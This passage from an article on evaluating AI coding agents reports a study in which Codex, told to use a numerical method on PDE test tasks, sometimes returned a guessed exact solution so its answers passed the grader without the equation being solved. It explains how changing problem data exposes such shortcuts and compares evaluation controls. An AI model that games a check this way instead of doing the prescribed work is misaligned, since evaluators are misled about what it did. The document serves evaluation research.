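Asking for a paper's results has a similar limitation. In ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues made the agents guess every answer without running code. The seven models guessed 1.8 to 8.3 percent of the answers correctly, whereas they scored 14 to 22 percent when they could run code. Few of the answers can have come straight from memory, but a model that can't recall any of a paper's numbers may still remember the equation that produced them.

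### Correct answers without solving the equation

*Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) shows how an agent can also get the right answer without using either its memory of the equation or the method in the document. A partial differential equation describes how a quantity such as temperature varies in space and time, and programs usually solve it approximately on a grid. Test designers often choose a solution first, put it into the equation, and calculate the heat source or other input that would produce it.

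In one dimension, for example, a designer might choose the solution u(x) = sin(πx) for the equation

−u″(x) = f(x)

Differentiating the solution u twice gives the input f(x) = π² sin(πx). The agent receives f and the values of u at the two ends, and has to find u in between. But f has the same shape as u, so the agent can guess sin(πx), check it by differentiating, and return its values without writing a solver.

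Linghu and Wang gave Codex, running GPT-5.2, 290 tasks of this kind and a guide that prescribed a numerical method. Codex attempted each task five times and passed 1,162 of the 1,450 attempts. In 120 of those passes, the program evaluated the exact solution. In five more, the program ran a solver but then returned the exact solution. Counting only answers that came from solving the equation numerically lowers the success rate from 80.1 to 71.5 percent.

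Most of these shortcuts were easy to spot because their answers were too good. A numerical method always leaves a small error, whereas these programs matched the reference to within rounding. For programs that were hard to interpret, the researchers changed the problem and ran the code again. In the example above, they might change the solution to

u(x) = sin(πx) + ½ sin(2πx)

which requires the input f(x) = π² sin(πx) + 2π² sin(2πx). At x = 0.25, the correct answer rises from 0.707 to 1.207. A program that solves the equation will follow the change, but one that returns sin(πx) will still give 0.707.

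This test classified all 45 programs correctly in a trial where the researchers already knew what each one did. Experts who read the code did much worse on difficult cases. Two specialists reviewed 90 programs with complicated code and agreed that 42 were not genuine solvers. The rerun showed that none of the 90 simply returned the known solution, although 28 worked only for problems that shared some feature of the original, such as a particular symmetry. This should make evaluators cautious about judging where an answer came from by reading only the transcript or program.

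The agent could usually solve the problem even when it had taken a shortcut. When Linghu and Wang repeated the tasks with an instruction not to use the exact solution, every program that passed did so by solving the equation, and the overall success rate fell by only 1.7 points. Of the 125 attempts that had returned the exact solution, 107 now passed. Similarly, an agent that writes an equation from memory may be able to read it in the document if told to.

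One task gave unusually clear evidence of source use because it mistakenly showed the agent an input with the wrong sign. In two attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the equation as stated and returned the negative of the reference answer, which the grader marked wrong. An agent working from the intended equation would not have returned the negative. When the researchers put the exact solution in the prompt, the agent instead solved the equation that matched that solution, and passed.

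### What each check can rule out

The checks answer different questions, so an evaluator has to choose them according to what is in doubt:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the source | That memory was enough, if the agent fails without the source and passes with it | Which part of the source helped, and what the agent used if it passes both ways |
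| Papers published after training | That the agent remembered the paper | Whether it knew the equation from earlier work or could derive it |
| Renamed variables | That the agent needed the familiar names, if it still succeeds | Whether it recognised the equation by its form |
| Transcript reading | Use of a document that the agent never opened | Recall that the agent did not write down |
| Code overlap | That the agent wrote a long, distinctive match independently | Recall of an equation in newly written code |
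| Changed problem data | That the program returns a stored answer | Whether its equation came from memory or from the source |

Papers published after a model's training are the most natural control, but a new paper often uses old equations. The evaluator should check that the equation did not appear earlier, including in a preprint, which may have come out months before the official publication. Alizadeh and colleagues found almost no difference between papers from before and after the agents' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Code scored 93.3 percent on the earlier papers and 96.2 percent on the later ones, while Codex scored 62.9 and 62.5 percent. The test also goes out of date, because the next model may have trained on the paper.

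Renaming can remove useful information as well as a cue for memory, as in the Qwen3-32B experiment. Deleting the names of papers and authors can do the same. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 28 social-science papers from an existing benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100 percent with the original material. After the researchers removed identifying details, Claude Code scored 88.9 percent and Codex 76.5 percent.

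The researchers take this drop as a sign that the agents had been using titles and names to help retrieve answers. That may explain part of the drop, but most of Codex's 23.5-point loss came from tasks on which it produced no answer, which rose from zero to 16.7 percent of the total. Missing documentation or damaged file paths could have caused those failures without any change in what the agent remembered.

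Testing the code on new problem data is the check most likely to mislead an evaluator who wants to know where the equation came from. If an agent's code for estimating kidney function works for a hundred new patients, it does calculate the estimate, but the agent could have written the equation from memory. To find out whether the agent used the document, the evaluator can change the equation in it as well as the patient data. This isn't necessary if the agent never produces the right coefficients in repeated recall tests but does so when given the article, because the article almost certainly supplied them.
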